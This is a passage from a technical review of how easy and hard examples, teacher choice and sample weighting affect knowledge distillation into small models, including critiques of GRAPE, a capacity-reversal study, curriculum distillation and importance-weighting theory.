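Other experiments vary the mixture of easy and hard examples without using a larger teacher. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, removed easy or hard images from the training data of image networks. They called an image easy if networks consistently classified it correctly early in training. Hard images tended to contribute more to performance on new data, but removing many easy ones also did serious harm.

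*Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers* (2025) mixes easy and hard simulations of fluid flow, where more obstacles or more turbulence make the flow harder to predict. Making about 10% of the training examples hard gave most of the benefit of training only on hard ones. This is useful because hard simulations take longer to produce.

Wu and colleagues tested a mixture more directly, using a method that keeps only the examples within one continuous window of difficulty. The student improved when they replaced a moderate share of the examples in the best window with random examples from outside it. This is consistent with Ghose and Ravindran's finding that the best sample for a small tree or linear model usually covers a wide range of difficulty.

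These experiments show that a few hard examples can be valuable and that large numbers of easy ones are not always redundant, but they can't show whether a teacher's confidence would identify the same examples. In the fluid simulations, the difficulty is known in advance and the answers come from a solver, so an example never seems hard merely because it is mislabelled. A teacher may have low confidence in a photograph because its label is wrong, so adding 10% of low-confidence photographs to a training set could help or harm the student.

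## Easy and hard reasoning examples for small language models

Small language models can be used to test whether easy examples help because the student is too small for the hard ones, and not only because data are scarce. To teach a small language model to reason, engineers often have a larger one write a worked answer to each question, then train the student to reproduce the answer token by token. A question can have many correct answers, so engineers can select questions, answers to the same question, or the teachers that write them. PACED weights questions, giving the most weight to those the student solves about half the time. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) trained students of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found it "paramount" to sample many worked answers per question.

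### GRAPE: choosing the most likely answer

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, keep the questions fixed and select among the answers. Their method, GRAPE, has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to each question, usually from different teachers.
2. Compute how likely the student is, before fine-tuning, to write each answer.
3. Train the student on the most likely one.

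The probability of an answer y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_S(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The difficulty score therefore comes from the student, and the teachers only supply the candidates. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small fine-tuning dataset can damage what a model learned in pretraining, and that familiar answers do less damage.

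As written, the rule also favours short answers. If a student gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.80, the natural logarithm of the product is −22.3. For a 200-token answer with a probability of 0.85 per token, it is −32.5. GRAPE would therefore choose the shorter answer, even though the longer one is more predictable per token.

In the first experiment, six teachers answered about 80,800 questions on coding, mathematics and logic, and the researchers removed the wrong answers. The table gives each student's average percentage across nine coding and mathematics scores after one epoch.

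| Student | Original answers | Strongest teacher's answers | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |

GRAPE did best for every student. The strongest teacher, with 405 billion parameters, was often no better than the original mixture. Qwen's gain is probably overstated, because its two scores with the original answers on TheoremQA, a set of questions about theorems, are identical to those of the small Llama student, which looks like a copying error. Without TheoremQA, Qwen's gain over the original answers falls from 11.6 points to 7.4.

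A second experiment, on 350,400 existing instructions, included a control with randomly chosen answers. GRAPE scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher than this control, while training on the least likely answers gave scores 2.0 to 3.5 points lower.

Answers can be too familiar to the student, though. When a fine-tuned copy of the student wrote the answers, a fresh student trained on them scored 4 to 7 points lower than one trained on the original answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety.

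### A reversal with size and training time

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, tested whether every student learns best from the answers it finds most likely. Two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, answered questions from MATH12K, a set of 12,000 competition problems. For each student, the researchers built two training sets with the same questions, one with the answers the student found most likely and one with the answers it found least likely. They trained five students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for five epochs, saved a checkpoint of each student four times per epoch, and tested every checkpoint on ten benchmarks.

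After one epoch, the three smallest students did better with likely answers on all ten benchmarks, and the others did better with them on eight or nine. After five epochs, the 1.5B student still did much better with likely answers, reaching 57.6% on the MATH test against 44.4% with unlikely ones. The 7B and 8B students did better with unlikely answers on most benchmarks, although their MATH scores rose by only 1.6 and 1.0 points.

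The next table shows the average of the ten scores at each student's best checkpoint. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because several published averages don't match them. No checkpoint scores are available for the 4B student. It did better with likely answers on six benchmarks and with unlikely ones on three, and tied on one.

| Student | Likely, epoch 1 | Unlikely, epoch 1 | Likely, epochs 1–5 | Unlikely, epochs 1–5 |
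|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 20.6 | 12.4 | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.4 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 44.1 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 66.2 | 61.7 | 66.6 | 68.8 |

Dang and colleagues call the pattern "Fast-Fit / Slow-Gain". Training on likely answers gives most of its benefit within the first epoch, while training on unlikely ones keeps improving the larger students for longer. In one example, the 1.5B student trained on unlikely answers copied the question and then repeated a wrong number, the 3B student got stuck repeating a formula, and the 7B student finished the problem.

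These results don't contradict GRAPE's. Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch, when likely answers also won here, even for the 8B student.

### How solid is the reversal?

The summary results take the best of 20 checkpoints separately for each benchmark, so the ten scores for one student can come from ten different versions of it. This inflates the scores of an unstable training run. For the 7B student, unlikely answers had the higher average at only five of the 20 checkpoints, and Dang and colleagues call this size a transition. The 8B result is steadier, with unlikely answers ahead at all 12 checkpoints from epoch 2.25 on, by about 2.8 points on average. The lead at the best checkpoint is 4.1 points according to the published averages, but 2.2 when calculated from the individual scores. The summary also shows unlikely answers ahead on nine of the ten benchmarks for this student, whereas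 the checkpoint results support six.

AIME has only 30 problems and AMC only 40, so the 8B student's lead on each is a single problem. An AIME score of 40% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Averaging over ten benchmarks reduces the noise, but the scores being compared are reported to three digits and still come from one training run per setting.

The students also differ in more than size. The 1.5B student is a base model with no training in following instructions, and it scored close to zero before fine-tuning, so much of its early gain must have come from just learning to present an answer. The 3B student is an instruction-tuned model, the 7B student specialises in mathematics, and the 8B student belongs to a newer generation. A comparison within the Llama family is somewhat cleaner. The 3B Llama did better with likely answers on nine of ten benchmarks. The 8B Llama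 did better with unlikely answers on six, but its best averages for the two were only 0.8 points apart (20.9 and 20.1).

Selecting answers by likelihood may also have meant selecting by teacher. Qwen students probably find a Qwen teacher's answers more familiar than Gemma's, so the comparison could partly be between two teachers. In the study, training the 3B student on unlikely answers made its outputs more probable under Gemma, while training it on likely answers did not, as would be expected if Gemma wrote most of the unlikely answers. Dang and colleagues don't report how many answers came from each teacher, how long the answers were, or whether they removed wrong ones. Repeating the experiment with several correct answers of similar length from one teacher would largely separate the effect of likelihood from these other differences. GRAPE did well in a partial test of this kind. With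 ten answers per question, all from Qwen2.5-72B, it raised a Mistral student's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark to 28.1%, from 25.8% with an existing dataset from the same teacher.

There is also no control with randomly chosen answers, so it isn't clear whether unlikely answers help the 8B student or likely ones hold it back. The learning rate falls over all five epochs and is still at about 90% of its starting value after the first. A run planned to last one epoch would lower it fully in that time and might give a different result, as in the curriculum experiments on images.

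### The theorems on low-capacity students

Dang and colleagues support their explanation with two theorems about linear classifiers. The teacher has weights w\*, the student starts with weights w₀, and the student trains on the teacher's soft labels. The first theorem states that training ends at

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

where P with subscript X keeps only the part of a vector that lies in directions covered by the training inputs. If the teacher's weights are (3, 4), the student starts at (0, 0) and every input lies along the first axis, the student ends at (3, 0). It learns nothing about the second weight because no example depends on it.

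The second theorem covers a student that can use only some weight vectors, which form a subspace F. It states that

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_{X_F}(w_* - w_0)$$

where X with subscript F is the part of the covered directions that lies within F. The idea is that a small student can learn only what is both present in the data and within its reach, so hard examples may contain knowledge it can't use.

The first theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain why one selection of examples should work better than another. Once the inputs cover every direction, the student copies the teacher perfectly, whether the examples are easy or hard. The second formula has the same limitation, since any two datasets that cover F would produce the same small student.

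The second theorem is also false as stated. A counterexample has a teacher with weights (1, 1), a single input (1, 1), and a student that starts at zero and can change only its first weight, a. The teacher's score for the input is 2, which becomes a soft label of 0.88. The student's score is a, so training continues until a is 2, but the theorem gives a = 1. The proof removes the part of each input that the student can't use, but the teacher's label still depends on that part, so the student's trainable weight grows to make up for it. The general intuition may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

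### Long reasoning and strong teachers

Another way to vary difficulty is to change how the teacher reasons. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared short worked answers with long ones, which try alternatives and recheck earlier steps. They also compared a large teacher (Qwen2.5-72B) with a small one (Qwen2.5-3B). They trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems and, in each comparison, kept only problems that both teachers had solved. The scores are average percentages over five mathematics tests.

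| Student | Long answers | Short answers | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
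| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short answers, and all five larger ones did better when trained on long answers. The switch occurs close to the size at which Dang and colleagues saw their reversal, and the two effects may be related, because long answers tend to have low probabilities. One 3B student trained on long answers kept repeating the same reasoning and failed to stop.

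The evidence about teacher size is weaker. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of Llama and Gemma teachers, and only the two students with 1 billion parameters or fewer did better with the smaller teacher in all three teacher families. Even the 0.5B student's 3.5-point gap in the table comes mostly from AMC, where it solved two of 40 problems after training with the large teacher and seven with the small one. The 3B Qwen student's "small teacher" is the same model as the student, so that comparison is between a large teacher and the student's own correct answers.

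Prior knowledge seems to matter as well as size. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had less trouble with long answers than an ordinary model of the same size, and base models had more trouble than instruction-tuned ones. This makes the reversal that Dang and colleagues found harder to attribute to size, since their 7B student is a mathematics model and their 1.5B student is a base model.

Li and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of answers, with one long answer for every four short ones, or one from the large teacher for every four from the small one. The results for the two 3B students were:

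| Training answers | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| One long to four short | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| One large to four small | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Students trained on either mixture scored higher than those trained on only one of its components. The researchers chose the ratio by comparing average scores on the same five tests, which favours the mixtures, and AMC accounts for more than half of the Qwen student's 2.5-point gain over training on short answers alone. But that student also gained 3.7 points on the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems, so the improvement is unlikely to be just noise. Answers averaged 1,249 tokens after mixed training, compared with 576 after short-only training and 3,385 after long-only training.

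One long answer in five may still be too many for some students. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that small students get much worse when their training data includes even a small share of long answers. It also describes "interpolated" teachers, whose reasoning style can be adjusted by degrees, and whose students typically do best at an intermediate setting.

### Matching teachers to questions

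If small students learn easy material best from weaker teachers, training could switch to a stronger teacher for the hard questions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, first tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They trained a 0.5B student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of the questions, with answers from one of three teachers. Before training, the student's accuracy was 41.4%.

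| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy, hard | Teacher's accuracy, easy | Student trained on hard | Student trained on easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 61.1% | 85.5% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 3B | 82.3% | 92.8% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| 7B | 90.6% | 96.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |

The 7B teacher gave the best results with hard training questions, and the 3B teacher with easy ones. But the two teachers differed by only 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, or about five and eleven of the 1,319 test questions, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Training on easy questions worked better than training on hard ones with every teacher, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This agrees with the finding that easy examples suit a small data budget.

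The full method, CLPD, combines a curriculum over questions with a schedule of teachers:

1. Rank the questions from easy to hard, either by the number of steps in a human-written solution or by the student's loss.
2. Discard teachers that are too inaccurate on the task, and order the rest from weakest to strongest.
3. Divide the ranked questions into as many groups as there are teachers.
4. Train on the easiest group with the weakest teacher's answers, then move on to the next group and the next teacher.

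The main experiments used two teachers, each covering half of the questions. The table compares CLPD with the better single teacher and with the best version that used only a curriculum or only a schedule of teachers. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Student | Single teacher | Curriculum or schedule alone | CLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen, 0.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
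| GSM8K | Llama, 1B | 42.7 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| MATH | Qwen, 3B | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| MATH | Llama, 3B | 13.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
| StrategyQA | Qwen, 0.5B | 51.8 | 52.6 | 55.5 |
| StrategyQA | Llama, 1B | 54.2 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen, 0.5B | 45.5 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama, 1B | 34.7 | 36.2 | 37.4 |

CLPD gained 1.6 to 3.8 points over a single teacher and 1.2 to 2.9 over the partial versions. The gains are consistent, but StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so students scoring 55% are only slightly better than guessing. Cao and colleagues also chose the accuracy threshold for teachers to suit CLPD, which may favour it a little.

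Reversing either the order of the teachers or the order of the questions lowered the Qwen student's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.2% with the loss-based ranking to 45.1% and 45.5% respectively, and the other tests showed similar drops. But both reversals pair the weak teacher with hard questions and the strong one with easy questions. They differ only in which half comes first, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on all four tests. The benefit may therefore come from the pairing rather than from training on easy questions first. Reversing both orders at once would keep the original pairing and test this directly.

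The pairing might work simply because the strong teacher makes fewer mistakes on hard questions. In the preliminary test, 18% of the 3B teacher's answers to the hardest questions were wrong, compared with 9% of the 7B teacher's. Cao and colleagues describe no step that removes wrong answers. If removing them produced the same gain, an engineer could do that instead of using the curriculum.

The schedule also seems to help only when the answers are written in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers during training and the teacher gives feedback on each token. On GSM8K, CLPD was competitive with on-policy distillation, but adding CLPD's schedule to it lowered accuracy, and a single strong teacher worked better.

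## What weighting does to a student's fit and to its test error

Weights can change the finished student only if fitting one training example better means fitting another worse. When a student can't fit every example, the weights help determine which ones it gets wrong. If it can fit them all, then after long enough training it may end up as nearly the same model whatever the weights.

### Why weights can wash out

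Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly. Under the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, it can then always lower its loss by multiplying its parameters by a larger number. This makes it more confident without moving the boundary. If c is that number, m is an example's distance from the boundary and w is its weight, the weighted loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-cm} = e^{-(cm - \ln w)}$$

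A weight of 100 therefore amounts to subtracting 4.6 from cm, which matters less as c grows. Suppose one example has a distance of 1 and a weight of 1, and another has a distance of 2 and a weight of 100. When c is 2, the second example's weighted loss is about 14 times the first's. When c is 10, the first example's weighted loss is 220 times the second's.

Training approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, so in the end only those examples matter. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why the weights don't affect this boundary. A whole-number weight is the same as repeating the example that many times, and repeating an example doesn't change which examples are nearest.

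Convergence can be extremely slow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a bound on the remaining distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The bound is smallest when the heaviest weights fall on the examples nearest the decision boundary. Weighting by a teacher's confidence tends to do the opposite, so it may slow training.

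A weight of zero removes an example from training, and removing one of the examples nearest the boundary can move the boundary. Selection can therefore have a lasting effect on a network that can fit every example, even where small positive weights do not.

### Experiments with networks that fit everything

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relationship to that number.

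Networks trained with different weightings also mostly agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but had different random seeds. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of the weighting, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random variation.

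The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. They weighted whole classes, not individual wrong labels, but the theory covers any positive weights. A large network trained for long enough may therefore memorise a wrong label even if its weight is only 0.05. Removing part of a class did change the network's predictions.

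These results apply to much longer training than most engineers use. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually stops after three or four. L2 regularisation, which acts much like weight decay, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, also preserved some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not preserve it.

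ProfWeight's gains on CIFAR-10 were measured on students trained for 500 epochs, but these students probably had weight decay and, like most residual networks, batch normalisation. The example weights could therefore have had a lasting effect even if the students had enough capacity to fit every image.

### Regularisation, early stopping and other losses

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to squared loss and to weights that change during training. For a linear model, each training step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. Weights change how far the parameters move along each input but never add a new direction. If the model has more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, only one reachable set of parameters fits every example, so all positive weightings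 that reach zero training loss end there. In the paper's demonstration on six MNIST digits, five 0s and one 1, ordinary training, class weighting and Group DRO all finished with the same parameters.

They prove a similar result for extremely wide networks, and show that a weak L2 penalty changes little. If training with the penalty still brings the loss below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. Regularisation must therefore noticeably worsen the fit before the weights can matter much. These theorems assume very long training and either a linear model or a huge network, so we can conclude little from them about a small student that stops early.

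Weights change the order in which a network learns, so stopping training early preserves their effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, it learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150 and the two rare digits by step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, training ends at the same solution with or without the larger weights.

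A network should take longer to fit an example that has a low weight. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that early training mostly follows patterns that many examples share. Once the network fits those examples, their gradients shrink and those of a few remaining examples dominate, which leads to overfitting. Stopping early avoids this stage, and giving the remaining examples small weights weakens it, so either method may partly replace the other.

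Changing the loss can make the effect of weighting permanent. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/(cm). For the two examples above, with distances of 1 and 2 and weights of 1 and 100, the second then has 50 times the weighted loss of the first, however large c becomes. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. Under their theory, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class should get a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the usual 10.

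### When the student has to make errors

For data that no linear boundary can separate, Xu, Ye and Ruan divide the examples into a part the classifier can separate and a part it can't. In the first part, the weights affect only the speed of training. In the second, they determine the solution, and training longer doesn't remove their influence.

The effect of a weight also depends on how close the student is to fitting everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a linear classifier with d inputs and n examples, where a share π of the examples belongs to the rarer class. For squared loss and normally distributed inputs, the weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error is

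$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}$$

If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4, because the other class is four times as common. That weight is right when examples far outnumber inputs. The formula gives a weight of 7 when there is one input for every five examples, and no weight can equalise the errors when there are two or more. A weighting that suits one student may therefore be too weak for a larger one.

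A much simpler student shows what the weights trade off. Suppose it can give only one probability to four similar inputs, whose labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If the odd example has weight w and the others have weight one, the weighted loss is lowest when the student gives label 1 a probability of

$$q = \frac{3}{3+w}$$

The table compares the unweighted student with one trained with a weight of 0.2 on the odd example.

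| Measure | Unweighted student | Weighted student |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Weighted training loss, with a weight of 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy on new data with the same proportions | 75% | 75% |
| Log loss on new data with the same proportions | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Log loss on new data if the odd label was a mistake | 0.29 | 0.06 |

As in the example of seven cats and three dogs, weighting leaves accuracy unchanged but worsens the log loss on data like the original. Large enough weights in the other direction would also reduce accuracy. With a weight of 4 on the odd example, the student would give label 1 a probability of 43%, so it would predict 0 and be wrong three times out of four.

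### Calibration and wrong labels

The weighted student is overconfident on these cases, with 94% confidence but 75% accuracy. This is harmless if only the predicted class matters. But a company that has a person check every case with a confidence below 90% would check all of these cases if it used the unweighted student and none if it used the weighted one. Recalibrating the weighted student on unweighted held-out data could correct this if its other predictions at 94% confidence are about as unreliable.

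If the odd label is a mistake and all such inputs belong to class 1, weighting brings the student's prediction closer to the truth. The weighted student has the lower log loss on new data if more than 86% of similar inputs have the label 1, a threshold that lies between the two cases in the table. That share is 75% in the training data, so the odd label must have at least about a 45% chance of being wrong for a weight of 0.2 to reduce the loss.

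An engineer could estimate that chance by checking the labels on a sample of the examples for which the teacher has low confidence. If half the labels are wrong, this kind of weighting should help. If a tenth are wrong and the remaining examples are ambiguous or rare, it will probably make the student's probabilities worse.

### Who bears the cost

The odd input might also be a rare case that the student could learn to recognise. Separating it from the other three would reduce the total loss by 2.25 in ordinary training but by only 0.75 in weighted training. Weighting would therefore make a student with limited capacity more likely to use it elsewhere.

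*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) offers evidence that smaller models lose accuracy on particular kinds of example. When many of a network's connections are removed, overall accuracy hardly changes, but the images on which the reduced and original networks disagree tend to be harder for both models and people.

Distillation, which puts implicit weight on examples the teacher is confident about, can also harm the weakest classes. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distillation with ordinary training on ImageNet. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all classes and over the student's ten worst classes.

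| Teacher | Student | All classes | Worst ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

Ten ImageNet classes together have only about 500 test images, so the individual figures are noisy, but the worst classes lost accuracy in all six cases. Rarity alone doesn't explain such losses. In versions of CIFAR with very uneven class sizes, distillation lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5 points when there were 100 classes but raised it by 4.4 points when there were ten.

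Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to the teacher's confident mistakes. They sorted the classes in the uneven 100-class data into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student usually did worse than the teacher in those groups. The student's log loss on test images was higher than the teacher's in all ten groups, even where the student was more accurate, so its loss of confidence in the right answer was not visible from accuracy alone.

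*SiNGER* (2025) reports a larger loss on photographs of plants and animals. A tiny image model trained without distillation reached 48.1% accuracy on common classes and 32.2% on rare ones, while a distilled student reached 48.4% and 25.0%. *SiNGER* attributes the drop on rare classes to the teacher's uncertainty about them, but the teacher's average entropy was only slightly higher for those classes (6.65 against 6.63), so this explanation is tentative.

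Rare examples can be worth fitting even when each appears only once. In the experiments of *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), models fitted their training data almost perfectly, including features that appeared in a single example. Their error on these rare features was roughly proportional to the noise in the data, and they did well on test data outside the training distribution.

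An engineer can also directly choose the trade-off between common and rare classes. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and Zhou, 2022) trains students with an adjustable balance between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst class. Its methods achieved better trade-offs between the two than the other distillation methods tested.

### A bound on margins and distribution shift

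Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, offer a theoretical argument for putting more weight on hard examples, within limits. They define an example's difficulty as its average loss across models trained on different random datasets. If its margin has mean μ and variance σ² across these models, the exponential loss gives a difficulty of

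$$e^{-\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

An example with a mean margin of 2 and no variance has a difficulty of 0.14, while one with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4 has a difficulty of 0.37. The second is usually further from the boundary, but it is harder because the models disagree about it, and a single teacher's confidence can't measure that disagreement.

Their bound says that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most

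$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}{p_w(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[y_i f(x_i) < \gamma\big] \;+\; \frac{L\sqrt{D+1}}{\gamma\, k^{(k-1)/2}\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \epsilon$$

Here p_w is the weighted training distribution, γ is a chosen margin, L is the largest size of an input, k is the number of layers and ε is a term that shrinks as n grows. The chi-squared divergence D measures how far p_w is from the test distribution.

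The first term of the bound counts the training examples with margins below γ. Zhou and colleagues argue that more weight on hard examples reduces it. But heavy weights also increase D, which makes the second term larger, so there is a limit to how much extra weight helps. If the original training data match the test data, the usual definition of the divergence makes D + 1 equal to the average weight times the average of one divided by the weight. For four examples with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, this is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the second term is 26% larger than without weights. Changing the 0.2 to 5 gives the same result. A weight of zero makes D infinite, so the bound is no use when selection drops examples.

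The first term is less convincing. Its formula is valid if the training examples are a fresh sample from the weighted distribution, but weighting normally applies to examples already collected. Suppose a classifier gets a quarter of all inputs wrong, in training and in testing, and those inputs have a weight of 5 while the rest have a weight of 1. The average weight is 2, so the first term counts each error as 2/5 and comes to 10%. With enough data the other terms vanish and the bound becomes 10%, although the true error is 25%. Changing the weights has lowered the bound without changing the classifier. More weight on hard examples can still improve the student, but only by changing what it learns, and this bound doesn't show that it will.

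Zhou and colleagues' practical advice is more reasonable. Wrong labels don't belong in the test distribution, so giving mislabelled examples less weight brings the training data closer to it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with added label noise, lowering the weights of the mislabelled images worked best. When some classes were much rarer than others, raising the weights of the rare classes helped them.

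### What distilled language models memorise

Memorisation is a measure of how well a model fits individual examples. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text. They trained two copies of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages, one by ordinary next-token training and one by distillation from the teacher. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

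| Model | Passages memorised | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 2.75 |
| Small model, ordinary training | 0.17% | 2.87 |
| Small model, distillation | 0.07% | 2.85 |

Distillation more than halved memorisation and slightly improved performance on new text. The improvement on new text was much larger for OLMo-2, another family of models, where loss fell from 3.67 to 3.44.

The student mostly memorised easy passages. Of the 706 it memorised, 676 had also been memorised by both the teacher and the ordinary small model. These passages were unusually predictable and compressible. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. This fits with *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), which found stronger and more persistent memorisation in larger models.

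Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and the ordinary small model had memorised but the student had not, to see why distillation reduced memorisation. The ordinary small model gave the correct words a high probability even though the high entropy of its predictions showed that it was uncertain, which the researchers call "forced memorization". They suggest that soft labels let the student stay uncertain. But the teacher was confident about these passages, so its soft labels should have been close to ordinary ones. The distillation temperature of 2, which softened the labels, may therefore explain part of the effect. Higher temperatures reduced memorisation further.

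A student trained without soft labels on text the teacher wrote also memorised only 0.07% of the passages. The rate is probably low because this student saw a passage's original continuation only when the teacher reproduced it. However, it memorised 50 of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, compared with 18 for the student trained on soft labels.

None of these students used explicit sample weights. Weighting ordinary training by the teacher's confidence could have a different effect, because it would put the most weight on the passages the teacher has memorised.

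### What a weighting study should measure

Comparing the unweighted loss on the full training set with the loss on new data helps show why a weighted student improved or got worse. Both comparisons in the table are with an unweighted student of the same size.

| Unweighted training loss | Loss on new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Training found a better student of the same size, as in the small-model effect |
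| Higher | Lower | The student overfits less or ignores wrong labels |
| Higher | Higher | The student has given up on examples that matter |
| Lower | Higher | The student overfits more |

The training loss must be measured on the full dataset, even when the student trained on only part of it. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), a student language model reached a training loss of 0.289 when trained on final answers alone and 0.314 when trained on a teacher's full reasoning, yet the answers-only version was far less accurate on later tests. Its loss was lower because its training data were easier to predict.

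Researchers should report log loss and a measure of calibration alongside accuracy on new data, because accuracy alone would not show the harm to the four-label student. Results for each class, or for the few worst classes, would show whether the average improved while rare cases got worse. Researchers should choose the worst classes on validation data, since which classes do worst in a small test set depends partly on chance.

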